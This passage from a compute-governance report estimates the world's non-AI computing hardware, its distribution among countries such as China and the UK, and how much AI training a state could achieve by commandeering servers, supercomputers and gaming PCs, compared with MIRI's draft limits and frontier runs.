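| All volunteer computing, December 2018 | 0.093 | 500 to 1,500 | 0.006% to 0.02% |
| Folding@home, 2020 peak, three-day count, native | 0.53 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.03% to 0.05% |
| Folding@home, April 2020, highest published figure | 2.4 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.12% to 0.24% |
| BOINC, November 2021 | 0.020 | 2,000 to 3,000 | about 0.001% |

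The first row's throughput comes from *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019). Anderson led the development of the BOINC software. Counting machines instead of measuring speed gives similar results. The 435,563 GPUs in the March 2020 table were about 0.2% of a stock of some 200 million graphics cards. Zimmerman and colleagues mention that technology organizations also contributed, so the share of privately owned cards was even lower.

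Anderson estimated that volunteer computing could potentially supply hundreds of exaFLOP/s. He multiplied 2 billion PCs by 3 TFLOP/s each, then allowed for participation and idle time. His estimate is at least 2,000 times what volunteers were supplying when he wrote (author's calculation). Part of the gap exists because he assumed that every PC is as fast as a new one with a good graphics unit. Much of the rest is probably because most people have never heard of volunteer computing.

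### Why the scientific tasks suited separate machines

Folding@home's developers divided each long simulation into "work units" that don't depend on one another. A volunteer's machine collects a unit from the project's server, works on it alone for tens of minutes to a few days, and returns the result. A slow connection therefore barely delays the work, and if a machine drops out, the server gives its unit to another.

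Anderson considers pooled scattered machines suitable for jobs where the number of tasks finished per day matters more than how soon any one task is done. He rules out jobs that need a lot of memory, or a lot of communication relative to computation.

Projects also have to check results from strangers' machines. BOINC's basic method runs each task on two unrelated computers and compares the answers, which halves the useful capacity. A refinement recovers most of the loss by checking machines with a good record only occasionally.

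Training a neural network is much less suited to scattered machines. Each adjustment to the parameters starts from the previous one, and the chips must share their adjustments several times a second in an ordinary run, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. In Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Jaime Sevilla calculates that sharing one full set of adjustments for a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take about eight days at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. V3's training needed about 235,000 such exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years at that speed.

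### AI training over the internet

Developers have reduced this communication in two ways. Each participant trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing anything, then sends a heavily compressed summary of the changes. Both methods lose some information, so the model learns a little less from the same computation.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind documented by March 2026. Participants shared their changes after every 30 steps, compressed to less than 1/146 of their original size. The table compares this run with two earlier ones. The FLOP totals for the two larger models were calculated for this report, at six operations per parameter per token.

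| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Total FLOP | 6 × 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Chips | up to 112 H100s | – | about 135 B200s on average |
| Time spent computing | 82% | – | 94.5% |

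Training Covenant-72B took about half the computation that would trigger a ban under MIRI's draft. Anyone could join without approval. At least 70 participants joined at some point, and an average of 16.9 contributed to each round.

These participants used data-center hardware rather than home computers. Lidin and colleagues expected each one to have at least eight B200 chips, and INTELLECT-1 ran on servers with eight H100s each. Eight B200s equal about 18 H100s at 16-bit precision (author's calculation), so each participant in Covenant-72B exceeded the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The run shows that separate data-center machines can train a model together over the internet, but it is weak evidence about untracked consumer hardware.

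Memory is one reason for this choice of chips. Each participant held a full copy of the model, and training a 72-billion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter takes about 1.15 terabytes of memory, as much as 36 RTX 5090s combined (author's calculation). Pluralis Research avoids this problem by splitting one copy among many machines, which lets consumer graphics cards take part. According to Epoch AI, it has used a volunteer network to train a 7.5-billion-parameter model, about a tenth the size of Covenant-72B.

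Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better because much of the work is generating and scoring the model's attempts at a problem, which machines can do separately. Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes to generate attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. The nodes that generated attempts used four times as much computing power as those that updated the model.

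### Efficiency against a single data center

The 94.5% for Covenant-72B is the share of time participants spent computing instead of exchanging data, not how close the chips came to their peak speed. With 20 participants, each round processed about 236 million tokens in 21 minutes. If each participant had exactly eight chips, that is about 500 TFLOP/s per chip, or 22% of the B200's dense 16-bit peak (author's calculation). Meta reached 38% to 43% with Llama 3 in one data center. Communication took only 5.5% of the time in Covenant-72B, so most of the difference must have arisen inside the participants' own servers.

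Some work also went unused. On average, 24.4 participants submitted results in each round, and the run's checking system accepted results from 16.9 of them, or 69%. The organizers kept a few spare participants to replace any who dropped out and capped the number accepted at 20, so much of the waste resulted from letting strangers join.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 Meta model that took nearly twice as much computation to train, scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B did slightly worse on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled. Training data have improved since 2023, and that improvement could hide a drop in performance caused by training over the internet.

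Experiments that isolate this loss give a clearer result. Epoch AI cites a study in which going from one copy of the model to eight did as much harm as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, the loss is

loss factor = 1.5^(log₈ n)

for n copies, or about 6 for 10,000 copies, as Epoch AI calculates, and about 15 for a million (author's calculation). This formula extends a small experiment a very long way and could be badly wrong in either direction.

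### How far such training could grow

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs over the internet grew about 20-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, compared with fivefold for frontier training. It estimates that these internet runs still used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier training. If both trends held, they would catch up in about five and a half years. Sevilla thinks the technical problems are solvable but doubts that these projects will gather enough hardware this decade.

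He uses two precedents to estimate how large internet training networks could become. At 2.43 exaFLOP/s, a network like Folding@home's would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's network of specialized machines is worth about $30 billion, enough to build an AI data center that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. He concludes that internet training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold.

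The Folding@home figure is the highest published one and counts x86 operations. At the native speed from the three-day count, 100 days would give about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, before any loss from pooling (author's calculation). But newer graphics cards are much faster at 16-bit training than the cards of 2020 were at 32-bit simulation. Bitcoin's machines can't train neural networks, and their owners bought them to make money. They show how much hardware payment can attract, but not how much idle computing power people would lend.

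Epoch AI also puts the throughput of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 1/300 that of a frontier data center. That estimate looks ten times too high. The batch sizes that Lidin and colleagues published imply about 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and the network's 160 chips have a combined 16-bit peak of only 3.6 × 10^17. At the lower figure, a frontier data center has nearly 4,000 times the network's throughput (author's calculations).

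### Participation, availability and pooling losses

The table lists the observed figures that an estimate of usable computing power can draw on.

| Input | Observed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Owners who take part | 5% to 10% | people who have learned about volunteer computing |
| | about 0.2% | all graphics cards, Folding@home, March 2020 |
| Time a machine is available | 60% | volunteers' desktops |
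| | 40% | volunteers' mobile devices |
| Sustained share of 16-bit peak | 22% | Covenant-72B, including communication |
| Loss from many separate copies | factor of 1.5 | 8 copies, measured |
| | factor of 6 | 10,000 copies, extrapolated |

The two participation rates and the two availability rates for volunteers come from studies that Anderson cites, except the 0.2%, which is the author's calculation.

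A desktop that is available 60% of the time, runs at 22% of its peak speed and belongs to a network of 10,000 copies would contribute 0.6 × 0.22 ÷ 6, or about 2% of its peak (author's calculation). In a single data center, the share is about 40%. The 2% is probably too high for home machines, because the 22% comes from data-center chips and a typical home connection uploads at about half the 110 megabits per second that Lidin and colleagues assumed.

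### Volunteers and compelled owners

A state could get a much larger share of owners to take part than volunteer projects do. Participation in those projects is low mostly because few people have heard of them and care about them, whereas a state could order owners to take part or seize their machines. It could also keep machines available more of the time, since a volunteer's desktop is unavailable mainly because its owner has switched it off or is using it.

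In other respects, volunteer projects overstate what a state could get by conscripting every PC. Anderson describes volunteers' machines as mostly modern, high-end computers with capable graphics units, whereas the state would get mostly slow laptops. Volunteers also install the software, pay for the electricity and want the project to succeed. Unwilling owners could unplug their machines, hide them or return false results, and checking for this would use up some of the capacity gained. Even willing owners lost interest quickly, since Folding@home's stated speed fell by about nine-tenths from its peak within a year.

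A state that forced people to contribute their computers would still be limited by slow home connections and the small memory of graphics cards. It could overcome those limits by moving the machines into one place, or avoid them by starting with cloud servers and supercomputers. Large sites are also far easier to link than homes. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how one developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over about a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart.

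## How the hardware is divided among countries

Agreements bind states, so negotiators need to know how much of the world's 23 million H100-equivalents of other hardware is in each country. Nobody publishes these figures, but indirect evidence suggests that China has between 13% and 27% of this hardware, a much larger share than the roughly 5% of AI chips that Chinese companies own.

### What can stand in for a national count

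The best data are for servers. The United States has 26.7 million general-purpose servers according to Berkeley Lab's model, about 36% of the world's 75 million. IDC puts China's share of server revenue at 16%, which probably understates its share of general-purpose servers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, counts units instead of revenue. Its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) reports that 19.6 million general-purpose servers shipped in China in six years. If world shipments averaged 12 million a year over that period, China received about 27% of them (author's calculation).

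The white paper also breaks down the world's computing power by country for 2021. CAICT multiplied each year's server shipments by the average speed of that year's servers, added up the results for the last six years, and converted everything to 32-bit arithmetic.

| | World total (exaFLOP/s, 32-bit) | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose servers | 369 | 37% | 26% |
| AI servers | 232 | 28% | 45% |
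| Supercomputers | 14 | 48% | 18% |
| All | 615 | 34% | 33% |

Europe had 14% of the total and Japan 5%. The figures for general-purpose servers look sound, because China's share comes to about 4.9 TFLOP/s per server (author's calculation), close to the 5 TFLOP/s estimated earlier for an older machine. But the previous edition, CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), explains that the statistics leave out personal computers, phones and small devices at the edge of the network.

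Data-center electricity is a weaker guide because countries measure it differently. CAICT's *算力经济发展研究报告（2025年）* (2025), a report on the economics of computing, estimates that Chinese data centers used 166 TWh in 2024, or 40% of the IEA's world total of 415 TWh. The American figures behind the earlier server estimate imply about 190 TWh for the United States, leaving less than 60 TWh for Europe, Japan and everyone else (author's calculations). That is too little, so CAICT probably counts facilities that the IEA leaves out.

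TOP500 entries are even less reliable, because submission is voluntary. China's share of the list's performance rose from about 2% in November 2025 to about 13% in June 2026, when LineShine entered (author's calculations).

Each country's share of consumer devices has to be estimated from population and income. Most adults own a phone, so the number of phones roughly follows population, though people in rich countries buy faster ones. Ownership of gaming cards and consoles depends more on income. CAICT found that server capacity closely follows economic output, with 17 of the top 20 countries for computing also among the 20 largest economies. Consumer hardware may be spread more evenly than servers, because a poor country can have many phones and few data centers.

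### What China's official total includes

China is unusual in publishing a national figure. The 197 exaFLOP/s reported for August 2023 belongs to a series from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) defines the total as the computing power of data-center servers, in three parts:

total = general-purpose + intelligent + supercomputing

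CAICT classifies servers that rely on CPUs as general-purpose capacity and servers with GPUs or other accelerators as AI capacity, officially called "intelligent" computing. Supercomputers are a separate class even if they contain GPUs, so the AI figure excludes some chips that could train AI.

The plan does not specify the numerical precision of its figures, but its examples suggest 32 bits. The plan equates one exaFLOP/s with about five Tianhe-2A supercomputers or 500,000 ordinary server CPUs. Five Tianhe-2As have a combined peak of about 0.5 exaFLOP/s at 64 bits and 1 exaFLOP/s at 32 bits. CAICT used nearly the same examples in 2021, and it states that its totals are in 32-bit arithmetic.

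CAICT's totals differ from the ministry's. CAICT put China at 202 exaFLOP/s for 2021 based on shipments, but at 140 for computing infrastructure. The ministry's 197 for August 2023 fits the lower series. Mixing the two series changes China's apparent share of world computing power. *全球重点区域算力竞争态势分析报告（2025年）* (2025), a report by the Chinese industry body 中国通信工业协会数据中心委员会, cites CAICT's world total of 1,397 exaFLOP/s for 2023 and gives China 33%, which may repeat CAICT's share for 2021. That share would be 461 exaFLOP/s, more than twice the 220 that the ministry was aiming for by the end of 2023. The ministry's target would give China a 16% share (author's calculations).

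### From 90 to 2,592 exaFLOP/s

The ministry put China's total at 280 exaFLOP/s for the end of 2024, including 90 of AI computing, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Three months later, CAICT's figure for AI computing alone was 748 exaFLOP/s. Almost all of this eightfold jump is due to a change from 32-bit to 16-bit figures. The V100, for example, is eight times as fast at 16 bits on its matrix units as at 32 bits on its ordinary circuits. CAICT labels the new figure as 16-bit, and it gives average growth of 49% a year over the previous five years, which is far too slow to account for the jump.

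The table shows the AI figure since then. The author calculated the last column on the assumption that the later figures are also dense 16-bit rates, which their publishers don't state.

| Date | AI computing in China (exaFLOP/s) | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2025 | 748 | 0.8 |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 |
| Reported in April 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 |
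| End of September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 |

Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports the figure for the end of 2025, which comes from China's National Data Administration. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the June figure. That figure has a better source than the September one, which comes from a Bulgarian newspaper's account of a Chinese computing conference, 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026).

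Some of the growth may come from better counting. CAICT said in 2025 that official statistics could not keep up with new capacity, and described a national platform where facilities register their equipment. The September 2026 figure was 146% higher than a year earlier, which implies about 1,050 exaFLOP/s in September 2025. On that basis, capacity grew by about 540 exaFLOP/s in the last quarter of 2025, but by only 290 to 410 exaFLOP/s in each quarter since (author's calculations). Either a wave of late registrations or a burst of construction could explain this pattern.

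Xinhua also gives an overall utilization rate of 71.4% for computing facilities but doesn't define it. The rate may measure something similar to how full data centers are, which the ministry's 2023 plan tracked. It can't be the share of peak speed that the chips sustain, because that is about 40% even in a good training run.

Comparisons that ignore numerical precision can greatly exaggerate the gap between computing totals. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), an article from the South China Morning Post, compares the official figure of 1,882 exaFLOP/s with China's combined score on the TOP500 list. The article warns that the two are not directly comparable, and estimates that the official figure would fall to between 120 and 230 exaFLOP/s by the list's 64-bit standard. That lowers the ratio to about 400 to 700. After LineShine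 joined the list, the ratio fell to between 50 and 90 (author's calculations). Company data centers account for most of the remaining gap.

The older figures are more useful than the new ones for non-AI hardware. Subtracting AI capacity from China's official total for the end of 2024 leaves 190 exaFLOP/s of general-purpose and supercomputing capacity. That is 34% of the estimated 560 exaFLOP/s in the world's general-purpose servers at 32 bits (author's calculation), a larger share than any server count suggests. Either China's official statistics use a generous measure of capacity or the world estimate is too low.

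If every province reported how much of its computing capacity was for AI, as Jiangsu does, adding up the non-AI capacity would update this number. The Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports 88.29 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2025, of which 65.51 was AI computing. The remaining 22.8 is about 12% of national non-AI capacity a year earlier (author's calculation).

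### The Global Computing Index

IDC, the Chinese server maker Inspur and Tsinghua University publish a Global Computing Index, which ranks countries by a score based on several indicators. The industry body's report cites IDC's finding that one more point on the index goes with a 0.17% larger economy. Points suit that kind of comparison, but they don't convert to FLOP/s, and a country with twice the score doesn't necessarily have twice the hardware. The index therefore can't be used to check the ministry's total.

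A separate estimate by IDC and Inspur provides a check on the official figure. They project that China's AI computing will reach 2,576.5 exaFLOP/s in 2026, up 87.9% from the year before (Global Times, *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, 2026). That implies 1,371 exaFLOP/s for 2025, 14% below the official figure (author's calculation). This gives the official figure some support, but the two are probably not independent. CAICT lists IDC among the sources for its own totals, and both may rely on market data on servers.

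### China's share of AI chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, or 25% of the total. These estimates imply a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which Chinese companies owned about 1 million (author's calculation).

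China's official figure for the same date is 1.6 million, which would be about 8% of the world's stock. Several differences could explain the gap:

- Epoch AI counts Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips in China, but not those of smaller Chinese makers such as Cambricon.
- It leaves out A100s and V100s sold before 2022.
- It leaves out smuggled chips. It cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist of more than 100,000 A100s and H100s in 2024. Even 200,000 smuggled H100s would raise China's share only from 5% to about 6% (author's calculation).
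- The official figure may include some sparse rates, which would inflate it.

The two figures are close, and both imply that China has a small share of AI chips. They are much harder to reconcile with CAICT's 45% for 2021. Part of the fall is real, since the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022 while American companies have bought millions of them. Epoch AI also finds that China's share has declined. But CAICT worked from server shipments and may have missed much of the hardware that companies such as Google build for their own use, which would have overstated China's share in 2021.

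### Ranges for four economies

The table divides the 23 million H100-equivalents of other hardware by location. The United Kingdom is the example of a middle-sized state (author's estimates).

| | Share of consumer hardware | Share of data-center hardware | Total (million H100-equivalents) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 12–26% | 16–34% | 2.9–6.3 | 13–27% |
| United States | 4–26% | 36–40% | 2.2–6.5 | 10–29% |
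| European Union | 5.5–18% | 10–14% | 1.4–3.9 | 6–17% |
| United Kingdom | 0.8–3.4% | 0.8–3.4% | 0.2–0.8 | 0.8–3.4% |

For the three Western economies, the low estimate of the consumer share is the country's share of world population, and the high estimate is its share of world output. The true share is probably in the upper half of each range because the fastest consumer devices are expensive. An American household is far more likely than an Indian one to own a PlayStation 5 or an RTX 5090.

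This method doesn't work for China, because its shares of world population and output are both about 17%. China's low figure takes into account that consoles have never sold well there, and its high figure assumes that its share of consumer hardware is the same as the share CAICT found for servers.

The data-center shares come from the server evidence above and also apply to older AI chips and supercomputers, for which there is no better basis. CAICT's 14% covers all of Europe, so it is the upper limit for the EU. This report has no separate server count for the UK, so the UK's limits also come from population and output.

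These shares are more certain than the amounts, because every national amount would rise or fall with the estimate for consumer hardware worldwide, which ranges from 9 to 50 million H100-equivalents.

China's share of other hardware is thus at least two and a half times its share of AI chips, and may be five times as large. China's other hardware also has a higher total peak speed than its AI chips, even using the official figure of 2.6 million for September 2026. In the United States, by contrast, the five largest cloud and internet companies owned about 14 million H100-equivalents of AI chips at the end of 2025, at least twice as much computing power as all the other hardware in the country (author's calculations). An agreement that limited only AI chips would therefore cover a smaller share of computing power in China than in the United States.

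### How to test a country table

Some widely circulated tables that rank countries by AI computing power contain impossible figures. A simple check is to divide each country's capacity by its number of chips. The next table applies this check to a ranking published by Voronoi (2025), a data graphics site (ratios calculated for this report).

| | H100-equivalents | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip |
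|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.6 million | 5.7 million | 7 |
| United Arab Emirates | 23 million | 188,000 | 122 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7 million | 54,000 | 130 |
| South Korea | 5.1 million | 20,000 | 255 |
| France | 2.4 million | 1 million | 2.4 |
| China | 400,000 | 628,000 | 0.6 |

Even in NVIDIA's mixed-precision comparison, which favors the Blackwell Ultra, that chip equals only 7.5 H100s. No chip comes near the ratios for the Emirates, Saudi Arabia or South Korea. The American figure would require almost every chip in the country to be a Blackwell Ultra counted at that rate.

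The ranking also conflicts with outside estimates. In the ranking, the top ten countries have a combined 79 million H100-equivalents, about four times Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world at the end of 2025. The Emirates alone would have more than Epoch AI's world total. At about $11,000 per H100-equivalent, the average price of AI computing at the end of 2025, the Emirates' capacity would have cost about $260 billion (author's calculation). Voronoi estimates that the whole world spent about $200 billion on AI infrastructure that year.

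Voronoi also gets the units wrong, equating the 79 million H100s with 79 exaFLOP/s. At 16-bit precision, they would reach about 78,000 exaFLOP/s (author's calculation).

Possibly the capacities include announced data centers, while the chip counts include only data centers with published chip numbers. Voronoi's text cites no source that would settle this. The table is unusable, including the entries that pass the first check, until someone traces its figures to the original data and definitions. China's 0.6 H100-equivalents per chip is possible, for example, but the table's total for China is less than half of Epoch AI's estimate and a quarter of the official one.

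### Location, ownership and control

A country's share also depends on whether hardware is counted by its location, its owner or who can decide what it runs. China's official figures are for facilities in China. Epoch AI's 5% figure is for chips that Chinese companies own, wherever they are. Voronoi describes countries as owning, holding or managing their capacity in different places, so the basis for its count is unclear.

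The difference between location and ownership is large for data centers. Microsoft has a cloud region in Qatar and Tencent has a data center in Saudi Arabia, according to the industry body's report. China's 2023 plan encourages its companies to build more facilities abroad, which would raise China's share by ownership but not by location. American companies own much of the cloud capacity in Europe, so European companies own less than the 10 to 14% of data-center hardware estimated to be on EU territory.

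Control of hardware can differ from both its ownership and its location. OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so it decides what runs on chips it doesn't own. Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries, which Epoch AI's figure doesn't include. A renter can use the hardware only as long as its owner and the government of the country where it is located allow it.

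A government may not be able to direct the hardware on its own territory at short notice. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced in September 2026 that it could monitor computing power across the country, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Assigning work to the machines also requires software connections and the operators' cooperation. By the end of 2025, China's national computing platform monitored 1,129 facilities and could schedule work on 110 exaFLOP/s. If that figure, like the national AI total, is for 16-bit computing, it is about 7% of that total, or 110,000 H100-equivalents (author's calculation).

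Consumer devices are usually in the same country as their owners, so counting them by location or by ownership gives each country nearly the same share. The owner of a PlayStation 5 controls when it is switched on, but Sony controls what software it will accept and can change that software over the internet. A government with millions of these consoles on its territory would need Sony's help or a way around their security to train AI models on them.

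## What a single state could commandeer, compared with frontier training runs

A state that took over ordinary hardware would get much less training out of it than the peak speeds suggest. The amount is a product of five factors:

training (FLOP) = national stock × share taken × sustained utilization × pooling efficiency × time

Sustained utilization is the share of peak speed that hardware maintains during training, and pooling efficiency is the share of that work that remains useful when many separate sites run one job together.

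AI Impacts' best guess for the combined peak performance of all the world's GPUs in early 2023 was 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 32 bits. As a rough example, suppose a state took 1% of that capacity and had 10% of the peak left after losses from utilization and pooling. It would have 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days. That is about 30 times the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft agreement, but about a sixteenth of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that trained Grok 4 (author's calculation).

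The 10% is a round number. A single well-run data center reaches about 40%, and PCs left in people's homes would probably reach 2% or less. Even at 2%, the total would be six times MIRI's limit.

### Which hardware is easiest to take

State supercomputers are the easiest, because the government usually owns them already and needs no special powers.

Cloud companies' servers come next, along with the older AI chips in the same data centers. A government would need to deal with only a handful of companies, but it would still have to prepare. China's national platform, for example, could schedule work on only about 7% of the country's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

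Banks, hospitals, factories and universities own most of the remaining servers. A government would have to deal with thousands of owners, each with its own network and software. Private devices are the hardest to take, because they have millions of owners and most are in people's homes.

The only private devices counted in the estimate below are gaming PCs, including laptops. Phones have too little memory and overheat, PCs with integrated graphics are too slow, and consoles run only software that their makers approve.

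### Legal powers

In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill national defense orders before other orders. Under such a requirement, a cloud company might have to rent servers to the government before serving other customers. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. The act no longer gives the government a general power to seize property, because its requisition powers lapsed in the 1950s. Most of its remaining powers expire unless Congress renews them.

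Outright seizure would need another legal basis. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could centralize AI chips using eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use in return for compensation. The same power could apply to ordinary servers. But a president can't simply order a seizure. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from taking over steel mills without authority from Congress.

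China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 goes further. Once the state has ordered a mobilization, the authorities can requisition equipment, facilities and premises from organizations and individuals, who have a duty to comply. The state must return what it takes or pay compensation. The law exempts homes and daily necessities. Data centers would clearly qualify for requisition, and gaming cards probably would too, since it would be hard to argue that they are necessities.

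Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 allows emergency regulations that requisition property, with or without compensation. The regulations must deal with the emergency, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. They would suit a flood or an epidemic much better than a training run that lasts months.

These laws show what a government could order, but not how quickly it would get working machines. American companies also own much of the cloud capacity in Europe, so a British order could put them in conflict with the US government.

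### Inputs for a large and a middle-sized state

The next table gives low, central and high values for China and the United Kingdom. Stocks are in thousands of H100-equivalents, measured by peak 16-bit performance, and the other columns are percentages (author's estimates).

| | Stock, China | Stock, UK | Share taken | Utilization | Pooling efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State supercomputers without AI chips | 11 / 17 / 24 | 0 | 50 / 80 / 100 | 10 / 20 / 35 | 100 |
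| Older AI chips | 50 / 180 / 540 | 2 / 15 / 54 | 7 / 30 / 60 | 20 / 30 / 40 | 17 / 41 / 67 |
| Cloud companies' servers | 90 / 330 / 950 | 4 / 28 / 95 | 7 / 30 / 60 | 5 / 10 / 20 | 17 / 41 / 67 |
| Other organizations' servers | 130 / 500 / 1,430 | 7 / 42 / 140 | 1 / 5 / 20 | 5 / 10 / 20 | 7 / 17 / 41 |
| Gaming PCs | 600 / 1,800 / 4,800 | 40 / 200 / 630 | 0.2 / 1 / 10 | 5 / 13 / 22 | 1 / 7 / 41 |

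The values come from the following evidence and assumptions:

- Stocks are the world totals for each class times the national shares estimated earlier, with cloud companies holding 40% of servers. China's supercomputer entry is LineShine alone. None of the large supercomputers outside Epoch AI's chip count is in the UK.
- For cloud servers and older AI chips, the low share taken is the 7% that China's platform could schedule. For gaming PCs, the low value is the 0.2% of graphics cards that worked for Folding@home, and the high value is the 10% of people who take part after learning about volunteer computing. The other shares are assumptions.
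- Utilization for older AI chips is at most the 40% typical of a good data center. For servers, the central 10% follows from the modest speed-up that Intel measured for its AMX matrix units, if the previous generation sustained 40% of its peak. For gaming PCs, 13% is the 22% achieved in the Covenant-72B run times the 60% of the time that volunteers' desktops are available.
- Pooling efficiency mostly follows Epoch AI's extrapolation, which gives 67% for 8 sites, 41% for 100, 17% for 10,000 and 7% for a million. The 1% for gaming PCs allows for slow home connections and for models too large for one card.

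Even the central share for gaming PCs, one percent, amounts to about 450,000 machines in China, roughly as many GPUs as Folding@home had worldwide in March 2020 (author's calculation).

The low, central and high values for time are 30, 90 and 180 days. The central value is close to the length of GPT-4.5's training, which took about 100 days.

### Results

| | China (FLOP) | UK (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
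| All inputs low | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^22 |
| All inputs central | 1.1 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^24 |
| All inputs high | 3.7 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^26 |

In the central case, China could do about 110 times as much training as MIRI's draft allows, or a fifth of what Grok 4 took. The UK could do seven times as much as the draft allows, or about a seventieth of what Grok 4 took. The low and high cases are extreme because they set every input low or every input high (author's calculations).

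The United States could probably commandeer somewhat more computing power outside frontier AI accelerators than China could. It has more servers, and Epoch AI's count does not include two of its large supercomputers, Frontier and Aurora.

Almost all of China's central total comes from data centers. Older AI chips supply 47%, cloud servers 29%, LineShine 19% and other organizations' servers 3%. Gaming PCs make up nearly two-thirds of the stock in the table but only 1% of that total (author's calculations).

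China could get much more computing power from gaming PCs by collecting them. If it took 10% of them, about 4.5 million machines, and ran them around the clock in 100 halls, they would add about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days and more than double the central total (author's calculation). Before training could start, the state would have to find, move, power and connect the machines, many of them laptops.

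The table below shows how China's total changes when one input takes its low or high value for every class and the other inputs keep their central values (author's calculations).

| Input changed | Low (10^25 FLOP) | High (10^25 FLOP) | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| National stock | 3.8 | 29 | 7.6 |
| Share taken | 3.3 | 22 | 6.5 |
| Time | 3.6 | 22 | 6 |
| Pooling efficiency | 5.7 | 17 | 3.0 |
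| Utilization | 6.2 | 18 | 2.8 |

The estimate depends most on the size of the stock, followed closely by the share that the state can take. The stock matters even more for the UK, where uncertainty about its size creates a 25-fold difference between the low and high results because nobody has counted the country's servers separately. Better counts of servers and older AI chips would therefore narrow the estimate more than better research on distributed training.

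The estimate of the share a state could take is weaker than the estimate of the total stock. Better sales data can improve a count of servers, but no government has ever commandeered computers on this scale, so the central estimate of 30% for cloud companies is not based on any precedent.

### Frontier runs and legal limits

The central results look small or large depending on the benchmark, so the next table shows how long each set of hardware would take to complete three amounts of training (author's calculations).

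| | 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's limit) | 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, central case | 20 hours | 8 days | 14 months |
| UK, central case | 12 days | 4 months | 17 years |
| LineShine alone, at 20% of peak | 3.4 days | 5 weeks | 5 years |
| 10,000 newer Intel servers in one data center | 3 months | 2.4 years | 120 years |

*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would start to require a license at the threshold in the middle column. Both would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP, and a run of that size would take China more than two years in the central case.

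A state would need a national effort to match a frontier training run, but it could exceed MIRI's limit with one state supercomputer or one large data center, without requisitioning any hardware. The estimate of how much computing power a state could commandeer therefore matters much less for a low limit than for a high one.

A frontier comparison should count only useful training, so the estimate subtracts pooling losses. A legal limit, however, applies to every operation the chips perform, including those that contribute little to training. Counting all of these operations raises China's central total from 1.1 × 10^26 to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP (author's calculation).

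Exceeding a legal limit also doesn't make a model dangerous, because MIRI's drafters set the limit below where they expect danger, partly to leave a margin for better algorithms.

### Electricity

Electricity use provides an independent check on the frontier comparison. An older server with a 32-bit peak of 5.6 TFLOP/s might draw 400 watts, which gives 14 GFLOP/s per watt at peak. A newer server with AMX gets about the same if it sustains 10% of its 131 TFLOP/s peak and draws 900 watts. Both power figures are the author's assumptions.

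At 14 GFLOP/s per watt, 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 10 TWh of electricity. Over 90 days, that is a constant 4.6 gigawatts before any losses from cooling or pooling, slightly less than New York City uses on average. At a pooling efficiency of 41%, it would be 11 gigawatts (author's calculations).

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. At 40% utilization, training Grok 4 on H100s would take about 0.35 TWh of electricity, or 160 megawatts for 90 days. CPUs would need nearly 30 times as much electricity for the same work (author's calculation).

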